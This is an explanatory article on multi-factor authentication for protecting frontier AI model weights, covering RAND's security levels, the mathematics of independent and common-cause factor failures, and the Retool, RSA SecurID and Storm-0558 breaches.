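# Independent and spoof-resistant authentication factors for protecting AI model weights and training systems

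## What is protected, from whom, and how a login works

Multi-factor authentication requires more than one kind of evidence of identity before a computer system lets a person or a machine in. Banks and government agencies rely on it, as do the companies that train frontier AI models, meaning models that match or exceed the best of their time. At those companies, it protects files that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. A thief can copy these files without removing the originals, and the copies run as well on the thief's machines as on the owner's.

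### The weights and the systems around them

The files hold the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts until the model does its job well. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, OpenAI describes them as "sequences of numbers" stored in a file. RAND (2024), a US nonprofit research organization, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the weights deserve protection ahead of most other things an AI company owns, because running a stolen model costs far less than building one. Rebuilding a frontier model takes computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements; RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has stolen the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and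 enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). These figures predate newer models, but the gap between the two costs is what makes theft attractive. A thief also escapes any usage limits and monitoring that the owner applies to paying customers.

Copies of the weights exist in many places. During training, software saves the weights at intervals as checkpoints, so that the company does not lose the whole run if hardware fails. A late checkpoint is worth nearly as much as the finished model. The finished model goes into storage, and each group of inference servers, which answer users' requests, loads its own copy. RAND distinguished five environments that need protection: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public programming interface, and installations that a separate organization runs on its own premises.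 In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects companies to confine them increasingly to data centers.

RAND (2024) urged developers to gather all copies of their model weights onto a limited number of monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with authorized access. Neither measure was widely used at the time, but RAND thought companies could achieve both within a year. Some of the experts RAND interviewed said weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered so small a group unnecessary or unworkable. The number matters for authentication because every authorized person gives an attacker one more login to try.

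Weights have properties that help the defender. They run to terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing a copy being sent out, and they are discrete files that can stay on guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories and can leak through a remark at a conference.

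An attacker may not touch the weight files until the last step, because several other assets can provide access to them. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes several of these assets at OpenAI. The company runs its research on Kubernetes, software that starts and manages programs across a cluster of machines. It authenticates staff through a central Microsoft identity system, stores credentials and other secrets in a key management service, and grants researchers temporary permissions through an internal tool called AccessManager. Infrastructure changes go through a restricted software pipeline and need approval from more than one party.

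Control of any of these can amount to control of the weights:

- An administrator of the identity system can create an account, or attach a new security key to somebody else's.
- A cluster administrator can start a program on the machines where the weights are loaded.
- Code from the company's repositories runs on those machines with whatever access the machines have, so a malicious change that gets through review inherits that access.
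- Identity systems commonly vouch for a user by issuing a digitally signed statement, which other systems accept on the strength of the signature. Whoever holds the signing key can produce valid statements for any user and never meets a login page.

RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes this last kind of failure, under the heading of secret material that undermines a protocol. A company therefore gains little from strong authentication on weight storage if it puts weaker authentication on the identity system. RAND likewise notes that one stray, less secure copy of the weights is enough for a theft to succeed, however thorough the rest of the security is.

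The theft of model weights also can't be undone. A company can cancel a stolen password, but nobody can recall or alter the weights on a thief's disk. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. According to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, a developer loses much of its ability to monitor use once weights circulate widely, and legal takedown requests work better against large models, which tend to need commercial data centers, than against small ones that run anywhere. A state or criminal group with its own hardware would have little reason to comply with such a request. An alarm can still help during the hours of copying, but by the next morning it is mostly useful for learning what was stolen, so much of the protection depends on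 stopping the wrong person at the login.

### Following one researcher's access

Logging in involves identification, authentication, and authorization, which people often run together in everyday talk. Identification is claiming an identity, as when a researcher types a username, which anybody could do. Authentication tests that claim. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidelines bind federal agencies and influence many companies, defines it as the process by which a claimant proves "possession and control" of authenticators bound to an account. Authorization is the decision to grant access, which software usually makes using information about the account. A researcher can authenticate successfully and still lack authorization to read the weights.

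Authentication shows only that whoever is logging in controls the right authenticators. The system then treats that person as the researcher, so a thief who controls the authenticators receives every permission the researcher has.

An authenticator is the thing that supplies evidence, and an authentication factor is the kind of evidence it supplies. NIST recognizes three kinds: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a phone or a security key (a small device that holds a cryptographic key); and something you are, such as a fingerprint or a face. Multi-factor authentication requires at least two different kinds. NIST's *Digital Identity Model* explains that a password plus a PIN is still a single factor, because the user knows both. Under the same guidelines, a biometric characteristic counts only when used with a physical authenticator.

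NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* classes the short code that a phone app displays as something you have, even though the user reads it and types it like a password, because only a device containing the right secret can compute it. A printed list of recovery codes is also something you have. One device can supply two factors. Some security keys work only after the user enters a PIN, which unlocks the key locally and never reaches the system that checks the login.

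Suppose a company hires a researcher to fine-tune a frontier model. Her access begins with enrollment, which has its own volume in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). At this stage, an applicant gives evidence of who she is to a credential service provider, the party that creates accounts and registers authenticators, which in this case is her employer. The company asks for documents, distinguishes her from people with similar names, checks that the documents are genuine and accurate, and checks that she is the person they describe. It then opens an account and binds authenticators to it, such as a password and a security key. This may be the only time anyone compares the researcher with her passport. Later checks compare the person logging in with the account record, so if the company has bound the wrong person's key, that person will pass all of them.

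At login, the user enters her username and uses her authenticators. A system called the verifier checks that each authenticator's response is valid, that the authenticators belong to the account she named, and that the account is still active. If all three checks pass, the verifier sends the result to the relying party, NIST's term for the service she wants to use, such as the training cluster's console. The relying party opens a session and checks her permissions. Many companies use single sign-on, in which one account and its authenticators serve many applications, so the same login may also give her access to the code repository and internal documents.

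At login, the system gives her browser a session token, a secret that the browser sends with each request. During the session, the servers check only that the token is valid and has not expired. They may occasionally require her to reauthenticate, to confirm that she is still there and still wants to be logged in. Until then, anyone who steals the token can use her session without her password or key.

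Eventually she loses the security key and has to use account recovery, the procedure for regaining control of an account without the usual authenticators. The company decides what evidence to accept, such as a recovery code it issued earlier or her answers to a help desk. If the company is satisfied, it binds a new key to her account. Recovery therefore gives the same access as enrollment did, often after a much weaker check.

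### Attacker classes and security levels

How strong those checks need to be depends on who is trying to pass them. RAND sorted attacks into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, as the protection a system needs against each class. The classes describe operations rather than attackers, so an operation on which a state agency spends only an afternoon may belong in a low class. Each definition gives the rough upper limit of a class's capacities, and each class includes the capacities of those below it. The definitions, condensed below, date from 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce them unchanged.

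| Class | Who attacks, with what | Level | What the system achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise spends several days and up to $1,000, with no infrastructure or access in place beforehand. | SL1 | It can likely thwart amateur attempts. |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional spends several weeks and up to $10,000, with personal attack infrastructure but no prior access. | SL2 | It can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, meaning moderate-effort or untargeted attacks. |
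| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to $1 million, with major attack infrastructure, or an insider with far fewer resources exploits existing access. | SL3 | It can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats. |
| OC4 | A hundred specialists from several professions spend a year and up to $10 million, with vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover. | SL4 | It can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. |
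| OC5 | A thousand specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, spend years and up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure and access that took decades to develop. | SL5 | One could plausibly claim that it thwarts most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions. |

The wording is weaker in the last row, which describes a plausible claim where earlier rows say "likely", and RAND wrote in 2024 that no organization could yet achieve SL5. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) concentrates on requirements with long lead times, such as buildings and hardware. The levels also appear in company policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that describes its own security levels as "generally aligned" with RAND's, a phrase the paper calls vague. The developer adds that its levels align with RAND's goals and principles,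 not with the specific measures RAND listed for each level.

The scale condenses interviews with about 30 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, and others thought no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The attacker classes are also defined by headcount, time and money, and AI is changing what a given budget buys. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that an AI coding agent solved each of a set of hacking exercises in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, where human participants with AI assistance had generally struggled. A defended corporate network is much harder to attack than an exercise, but a company that plans for OC2 should probably still expect more skill from that class than the 2024 description implies.

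RAND's security levels first cover insiders at SL3. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2 but leaves them out of that level's threat model, so a company that meets SL2 is not claiming to be protected against its own employees. Authentication does little against a dishonest researcher, because she logs in as herself with genuine evidence. Protection against her has to come from limits on what she may do, monitoring, and requiring a colleague's approval. RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders posing as insiders, and an outsider who has defeated the login is doing that.

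Against an outsider, the login itself has to resist attack, and using multiple factors doesn't guarantee that it will. A password and a code from a phone are different factors by NIST's definition, yet the user types both into the same web page. RAND asks for independent layers of security from SL3 upward, and the same requirement applies within a single login. The factors should fail separately, so that defeating one brings an attacker no closer to defeating the other. The attacker should also be unable to fake either one.

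## What it means for two factors to be independent

Two authentication factors are independent against a specified attacker if defeating one does not make that attacker more likely to defeat the other. People also call factors independent if they are of different kinds, such as something known and something held, or if the system neither generates one from the other nor uses one to protect the other. These two properties are easier to check, but a single attack can still defeat both factors of a login that has both properties.

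Software engineers have also confused different senses of "independent". In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) recall early papers in which "independent" teams wrote "independent" programs in the hope that these would fail "independently". Only the last use has a formal definition, and they judge that claims of this kind of independence are rarely if ever correct.

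### Different kinds and separate construction

*Excavating Vulnerabilities Lurking in Multi-Factor Authentication Protocols* (Ang, Chekole and Zhou, 2024) turns the two easier properties into criteria for reviewing published login protocols. Distinctiveness requires each factor to come from a different category. Independence is a structural criterion, which requires that no factor be generated from, encrypted by or otherwise protected by another. The paper reports serious flaws of various kinds in ten protocols. Most of these were published in leading security journals and conferences, and most had formal security proofs.

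One of the ten, a protocol for connecting industrial machines, fails both criteria. The client machine's two factors are secret keys, both of which are things it holds. The server's factors include tags attached to stored sensor data. The client's second key is used to calculate each tag, and its first key protects the tags in transit, so a thief who obtains the keys has part of what is needed to obtain the tags.

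Another protocol combines a long-term key with items of historical data, which Ang and colleagues count as a different category of factor. The two machines use both to calculate a session key, the secret that encrypts the rest of their conversation. But the historical data's contribution crosses the network protected only by a mask that anyone with the long-term key can remove. An eavesdropper who has stolen that key can therefore calculate the session key without any of the historical data, so the two factors are not independent even though they are of different kinds.

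Structural independence doesn't guarantee separate failure either. Suppose a researcher memorizes a password and uses a phone app that computes codes from a secret the server chose at random. Neither factor is derived from the other or protects it. But an attacker who lures her to a fake login page can ask for both, and if she types the password, she will probably type the code too. If 1% of lures obtain the password, and 90% of the people who give it up also give up the code, the attacker gets both in 0.9% of attempts. These numbers are illustrative, as are all the probabilities in this section's examples of logins and attackers.

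Factors of the same kind can also fail separately. Duque Anton, Fraunholz and colleagues (2018), in *Putting Things in Context*, write that two factors of one kind are only as secure as that kind. This seems too strong, because a thief who steals a wallet gets every badge in it but not a token kept in an office safe. The structural criterion is also too strict in places. Read literally, it rejects a security key that a PIN unlocks, even though someone who steals the key still lacks the PIN. Both criteria help find mistakes in a design, but neither shows how likely an attacker is to defeat the two factors together.

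### Calculating joint failure

Let *p* be the probability that a specified attacker defeats factor A, and *q* the probability that the same attacker defeats factor B. The failures are statistically independent if the probability of defeating B is *q* whether or not the attacker has defeated A. The probability of defeating both is then *p* × *q*. If *p* and *q* are both 0.01, the attacker defeats both factors with probability 0.0001.

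The definition at the start of this section is slightly looser than statistical independence because it includes cases where defeating one factor makes defeating the other less likely, for example because the first attack sets off an alarm. The probability of defeating both factors is then lower than the product of their individual probabilities, which benefits the defender.

Without any assumption about dependence, the two separate probabilities only confine the joint probability to a range:

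max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

The lower bound matters only for weak factors. If A fails in 70% of attempts and B in 60%, both must fail together in at least 30%, because the two rates add up to 130%. The joint probability reaches its upper bound when every attack that defeats the harder factor also defeats the easier one, so the easier factor adds no protection. For two factors that each fail with probability 0.01, the joint probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.01, and the top of that range is a hundred times the product of the two probabilities. Testing each factor separately cannot narrow this range.

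Engineers commonly fill the gap with a common-cause model. It splits each component's failures into those that arise separately and those that come from a single event that defeats every component at once. The shared fraction is known as the beta factor. If each authentication factor fails with probability 0.01 and a tenth of that comes from a shared event, the joint probability is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.00108

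The first term is the chance of the shared event, and the second is the chance that both factors fail separately. The total is about eleven times the figure for independent factors, and the shared event accounts for more than 90% of that total.

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites data on redundant hardware in which the shared fraction ranges from 0.07 to 0.4. Nobody has shown that login factors fall in the same range, but applying it to the example gives a rough idea of how much shared failures could matter.

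| Shared fraction | Probability that both factors fail | Multiple of the independent figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00010 | 1 |
| 0.07 | 0.00079 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.00108 | 11 |
| 0.4 | 0.00404 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.01000 | 100 |

Under this model, improving each factor also helps the pair less. Cutting each factor's failure rate tenfold would cut the joint rate a hundredfold if the factors were independent, but only about elevenfold with a constant shared fraction of 0.1. Littlewood doubts that the fraction stays constant, since common faults may differ in kind from the faults that ordinary improvement removes. In the worst case, the probability of the shared event stays at 0.001 however much the factors improve. Cutting each factor's failure rate from 0.01 to 0.002 would then lower the joint rate only from 0.00108 to 0.00100.

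### An experiment with separately written programs

Some of the best evidence on whether separately built things fail independently comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

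Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared every output with that of a separate, heavily tested version.

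Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two cases. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so using different universities did not prevent shared failures. About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0.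 That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The joint failure rate for this fault therefore equaled its upper bound, min(*p*, *q*).

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had tested only one small application, and they wrote in the original paper that the result might not extend to others. They concluded only that the combined system might be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that multiple versions were useless.

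Two studies from 2026 found the same pattern in programs written by AI. In one of them, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the interceptor experiment with coding agents instead of students, varying the agent, the model and the programming language. Of 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance test. On a million cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed.

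In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Majority votes among three or five programs achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. Manual inspection of the code showed that failures on different test cases often had the same root cause. Defenders therefore have reason to investigate why two factors failed, even when the incidents look unrelated.

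These experiments tested programs rather than login factors, and they used random or prepared test cases, whereas a login faces an opponent looking for cases that make it fail. The comparison is still somewhat informative. Using separate teams, languages and models reduced the obvious connections between the programs, but their failures still coincided. Buying a password system from one vendor and a code app from another is the same kind of separation, and there is little reason to expect it to work better.

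### Why the failures coincide

An explanation was available before the journal version of the experiment appeared. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined the whole population of programs that programmers might write to a given specification. For each input *x*, they defined an intensity θ(*x*), the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. A difficult input has a high intensity. If a company picks two programs at random from the population, the chance that both fail on a particular input is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

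P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is never negative, so the joint probability is never below the product of the averages. It equals the product only if θ is the same for practically every input, so that no input is harder than another. Eckhardt and Lee therefore distinguish choosing programs independently, which a company can arrange, from the programs failing independently, which does not follow. Littlewood describes Hughes's similar model for hardware, in which operating conditions replace inputs. If one of two emergency cooling pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too.

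The same mathematics applies to logins if attackers take the place of inputs. Suppose that 90% of attackers beat each factor with probability 0.01, and the other 10% beat each with probability 0.9. Suppose also that the factors are perfectly independent for any single attacker. The defender, who cannot tell which sort of attacker is at the door, faces these rates:

- Each factor, taken by itself, fails with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099.
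- The product of the two averages is about 0.0098.
- The actual joint failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.9² ≈ 0.081.

The joint rate is about eight times the product, even though the factors share no component. An attacker who has beaten one factor is very probably one of the skilled 10%, so the chance that the other factor also fails rises from about 10% to 82%. A company that pools its incident records and multiplies the average rates will therefore underestimate the joint rate. For this reason, the definition of independence has to name an attacker, and it makes sense to assess a login separately against each of RAND's operational capacity classes.

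#### Choosing factors with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods, so that each method has its own difficult inputs. The variance then gives way to a covariance, a measure of how far the two sets of difficulties coincide:

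P(both fail) = average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

If the inputs more likely to defeat one program are less likely to defeat the other, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would. Littlewood and Miller proved that this is possible in theory, but they did not show that a company can achieve it.

In a variant of the previous example, 10% of attackers specialize in factor A, beating it with probability 0.9 and factor B with probability 0.01. Another 10% specialize in B, with those probabilities reversed, and the remaining 80% beat each factor with probability 0.01. Each factor still fails with probability 0.099, so testing the factors separately would not distinguish this case from the previous one. However, the probability that both fail drops from 0.081 to about 0.0019, less than a fortieth of the earlier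 rate and well below the product of the two individual failure rates.

Littlewood and Strigini applied the covariance formula to security, using the example of intrusion detectors, and distinguished several ways of pursuing diversity. "Separation" means isolating the components from common influences, which can at best make them independent. "Forced diversity" means building the components differently without knowing exactly how this will change their weaknesses. In "tailored diversity", the designer knows something about each component's weaknesses and picks another that is strong where the first is weak. For a login, the designer would identify which attacks get past the password and choose a second factor that resists them. A second factor that performs better on average may be the worse choice if it has the same weaknesses as the password.

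The failure rates within each attack type also give an upper bound on the joint failure rate, which holds however dependent the factors are within each type. The defender takes the lower of the two factors' failure rates for each type and averages the results, weighted by how common each type is. In the example with specialists, the lower rate is 0.01 for every type, so the joint rate cannot exceed 0.01. Without sorting attacks by type, the bound would be 0.099. In the example with the skilled 10%, sorting doesn't lower the bound, because the same attackers are good at defeating both factors.

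Tailoring can do only a limited amount about overall capacity. RAND's classes are cumulative, so a higher class should be at least as good against both factors. If success against both rises together, the covariance across the classes cannot be negative. Negative covariance must come from differences in method among attackers of similar capacity, such as between a group that deceives people and a group that breaks software, and a state agency can employ both groups.

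### When the attacker chooses

All these formulas average over attacks. One objection is that attackers don't choose attacks at random; they study the system and take the weakest path. On this view, a probability of 0.01 means little, because an attack either works or it doesn't, and a competent adversary will find one that works.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability can be used to reason about deliberate attacks, because the system's owner still doesn't know who will attack, when, or by what method, and the attacker is uncertain about the system. For one-off events, probability has to express strength of belief instead of a measured frequency. They concede that extrapolating from statistics is close to impossible for attacks by hostile governments, but argue that even with guessed numbers, a designer can use a model to show that one design is better than another across a wide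 range of values.

The reply defends probabilistic reasoning better than it defends any particular number. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where the required failure rates are extremely low, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. Login security has a milder version of this problem. To support a joint failure rate of 0.0001 with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 30,000 representative attacks without a double failure. No company has observed that many state operations against its logins, and even if one had, the next operation might use a new method.

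When attackers can choose their method, a defender should look at the method most likely to beat both factors, among those available to a given attacker. In the example with the skilled 10%, suppose that the two success rates belong to two methods, and that every attacker can use either. All of them will pick the method that beats each factor with probability 0.9, so the joint rate becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, ten times the average over the mixed population. Littlewood and Strigini recognize that attackers control the mix of attacks, but their formulas take a mix as given.

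Factors with different weaknesses still help against an attacker who can choose the method of attack, because no single method is likely to defeat both. In the example with specialists, the best single method succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. An attacker who can carry out both methods brings the probability back up to 0.81, but has to prepare two operations and keep the first unnoticed during the second. That may be too much for a lone professional working within RAND's OC2 limits, but a state agency would probably consider it routine.

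Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about the 13 root servers that direct internet traffic. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, the work grows with the number of servers. If all of them share one hidden defect, the extra servers add almost no work. If corrupting one server is enough to mislead the set, each extra server gives the attacker another target. Whether extra servers add protection depends on how the attack reaches them, which a designer can often examine without estimating a probability.

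A structural analysis of this kind can use minimal cut sets. A cut set is a combination of failures that lets the attacker in, and it is minimal if removing any one failure would keep the attacker out. If an attacker can get through a login only by defeating factors A and B separately, the only minimal cut set is {A, B}. If a single event C defeats both, {C} is another. In the common-cause calculation, {C} contributed 0.001 to the joint failure rate and {A, B} only 0.000081, but a defender can see the problem without those figures. An attacker who can bring about C has no reason to attack the factors separately, and strengthening A or B will not stop him. The defender has to remove C or make it harder to bring about than defeating both factors separately.

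This answers much of the objection, since a list of cut sets is a list of the paths among which the attacker chooses. But a basic list doesn't record that one attacker is skilled against both factors, or that a careless employee is careless with both, so the mixed-population problem needs separate treatment. The list also includes only the paths the analyst thinks of. Ang and colleagues describe a protocol that uses a password, a biometric and a smart card. Its designers assumed that an attacker could obtain only one value in an equation at a time. However, two of the values cross the network in the open, and an eavesdropper who also learns the user's identifier can combine them to calculate the session key. The designers' assumption therefore excluded a cut set that doesn't contain the password, the biometric or the card.

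In an ordinary company login, the single points of failure tend to be things both factors pass through or rely on, such as the browser, the phone or the help desk, rather than the factors themselves.

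## How different-looking factors fail together

A researcher's password and one-time code may look like separate obstacles even when both pass through the same laptop, are stored in the same cloud backup and rely on the same company's signing key. Eight shared causes of failure like these recur in company logins.

| Shared component | Factors it joins | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The user's device | A password manager and a code app on the same phone or laptop | A second device that supplies one of the factors |
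| The phone number | Login codes and password resets that both arrive by text message | Login and recovery methods that don't depend on the number |
| The cloud account that backs up secrets | Saved passwords and the secrets behind app codes | Separate backup accounts, or code secrets that never leave the device |
| The communication channel | A password and a code that the user types into the same page | A response that works only for the genuine site |
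| The identity provider | All the factors of every application behind single sign-on | A further check that the application makes for itself |
| The signing key behind the provider's tokens | All the factors of every account the key covers | Short-lived keys that each cover few accounts, and a record of every token issued |
| The manufacturer of the tokens | One user's tokens for two systems, or two administrators' tokens | Secrets that the customer generates, or that the device creates and keeps inside |
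| The user's own judgement | Anything the user can type, read aloud or approve | A protocol that checks who is asking |

Some of these connections are easy to miss because the factors start out separate. A researcher receives a text-message code over the phone network, but she types it into the same browser as her password, where a fake page can collect both. The phone network would keep the factors separate only if she also replied over it, and even then she might approve a login that someone else had started.

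Account recovery can make a password and a texted login code depend on the same phone number. If a company sends login codes to a number and also accepts a text message from it as grounds for resetting the password, whoever controls the number can obtain both. In an attack called SIM swapping, the attacker gains control by persuading the phone company to move the number to a new SIM card, without needing the researcher's phone.

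### A backup that held the codes

Retool, which makes a platform for building software, published its own account of an August 2023 intrusion. Several employees received text messages, supposedly from the IT department, about a problem that would block their health insurance enrollment. The messages linked to an imitation of the company's login portal, and Retool had recently announced that it was moving its logins to Okta, an identity provider. Almost everyone ignored the messages, but one employee logged in and filled in a form for a second factor. The attacker then called the employee, using what Retool describes as a deepfake of a real colleague's voice. The employee grew suspicious during the call but still gave the caller one more code.

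With that code, the attacker registered a new device on the employee's Okta account and could then produce valid Okta codes. The Okta account gave the attacker access to the employee's Google account. The employee's code app was Google Authenticator, and The Hacker News' *SMS-Based Phishing Attack* (2023) reports that in April 2023 the app gained a feature that copies the secrets behind its codes to the user's Google account. The employee had turned this feature on, so the attacker had the codes for Retool's private network and internal administration systems. The attacker used them to take over the accounts of 27 customers, all in the cryptocurrency industry.

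Retool's customer support system required a connection to the private network, a single sign-on login and a further code. Retool points out that a Google session alone would not have opened it. However, getting past the first layer gave an attacker access to the account that held the codes for the later ones. In Retool's words, multi-factor authentication "had silently (to administrators) become single-factor-authentication".

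Retool blames Google for steering users toward the backup feature and for giving administrators no central way to turn it off. The backup let the attacker get further, but the attacker first got in by deceiving an employee with a fake page and a phone call. The feature also keeps users from losing all their codes when they lose a phone. A company could meet the same need by registering a second authenticator for each employee and keeping it in a safe.

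The attacker's control of Retool's cloud didn't affect customers who ran Retool's software on their own servers, because that version loads nothing from the cloud and doesn't trust it.

### Secrets that the supplier kept

RSA's SecurID is a small device that displays a constantly changing code. The device and the customer's server both calculate the code from a shared secret, called a seed, so anyone who has the seed can calculate the code too. In March 2011, RSA's *Required Actions for SecurID Installations* told customers that attackers had extracted information related to SecurID from RSA's systems. The notice did not mention seeds. RSA was confident that the information did not enable a "successful direct attack" on a customer, but warned that it could weaken a login "as part of a broader attack".

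That distinction makes sense if the attackers did take seeds. Someone with a customer's seeds can produce codes but still needs the matching PIN or password, and has to find out which employee carries which device. The stolen data would be one member of a two-member cut set. Much of RSA's advice concerned the other member. RSA urged customers to enforce strong PINs, to stop employees giving out usernames and credentials by phone or email, and to check what their help desks might reveal.

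What the attackers obtained is still disputed. Sophos' *Recent Events Cause Re-assessment of SecurID Integrity*, written a few months later, reported growing evidence that the seeds were no longer secret, although RSA had not directly confirmed it. In June 2011, RSA confirmed that attackers had used information from the March breach in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin, a US defense contractor. IT Pro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* reported that RSA was offering new devices to some customers. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) treats the theft of the secret keys as fact and reports that tens of millions of people used the devices at the time.

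Sam Curry, RSA's chief technology officer in 2011, gives a different account in Cybereason's podcast episode *RSA Breach*. He says the stolen file was encrypted, and the attackers tried to break in again five weeks later. By October, RSA had concluded that they probably came back for the decryption key, which meant they had never obtained it. Curry therefore calls the breach "probably a non-event". This is hard to reconcile with RSA's statement about Lockheed Martin, unless the attackers there used other information from the March breach. Curry also has an obvious interest in the milder version.

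In 2011, SecurID customers could protect their own servers and PINs, but they could not see into RSA's systems to tell whether their seeds were safe. If a customer used SecurID for both its private network and its administration console, the same theft put both at risk, even if employees carried a different device for each. Sophos advised buyers to ask which materials have to stay secret and where they are stored. A theft from the supplier would not expose these secrets if customers generated the seeds themselves, or if each device created its own private key and never released it, although a flaw in the chip would still affect every device of that model.

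### One signing key for every mailbox

In May and June 2023, an espionage group bypassed the login by forging the signed tokens that Microsoft's identity system uses to confirm who a user is. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and several investigators link it to China. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the group read mailboxes at 22 organizations and more than 500 personal accounts. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

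Two failures made this possible. The first was the theft of a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after a major outage linked to the manual process. Nothing alerted staff to the age of the keys still in use.

The second failure was in the software that checked tokens. Customers had asked for a single place to look up Microsoft's signing keys, so Microsoft listed its consumer and enterprise keys together. It did not adequately update the checking software to tell them apart, so enterprise mail began to accept tokens signed with a consumer key. The stolen key alone was a cut set for a personal mailbox, while the cut set for a government mailbox consisted of the key and the checking flaw. Neither cut set included anything that belonged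 to the victim, so a longer password or a better second factor would have made no difference.

Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24 and almost immediately saw Storm-0558 using phishing to try to regain access to the same mailboxes. The group had used the key to bypass the users' authentication factors, and it targeted the users themselves only after the key stopped working.

As far as is publicly known, nobody outside the group has worked out how it got the key. Microsoft pursued 46 hypotheses and published one explanation, that the key had ended up in a crash report, but later conceded that it had found no such report. The investigation was still open when the Board finished its review in March 2024. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its staff had written an alert that used a log Microsoft then sold only with a premium license.

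The Board listed measures that would have prevented, limited or helped to detect the intrusion, each of which at least one major cloud provider already used:

- Separate keys for separate customers limit how many accounts one stolen key can open.
- Frequent, automatic replacement of keys limits how long a stolen key works. A key from 2016 would have been useless in 2023.
- A provider can record each token it issues and check later requests against the record, which exposes a forgery even if its signature is valid. This doesn't work for outside services that rely on the provider's tokens.
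- Isolated hardware can hold the signing keys and release as little key material as possible.
- Tokens bound to one request or session are no use to a thief who copies them. This addresses stolen tokens more than forged ones, but victims in 2023 spent a lot of time investigating whether somebody had stolen theirs.

The Board also recommended that all of a provider's services check tokens with the same software library. This reduces diversity, so a bug in the library would affect every service. But an attacker needs only one service that accepts a bad token, and each additional library is another chance to find one. Microsoft's services used a variety of libraries, which made it harder to check tokens correctly everywhere and slowed the repair of the flaw.

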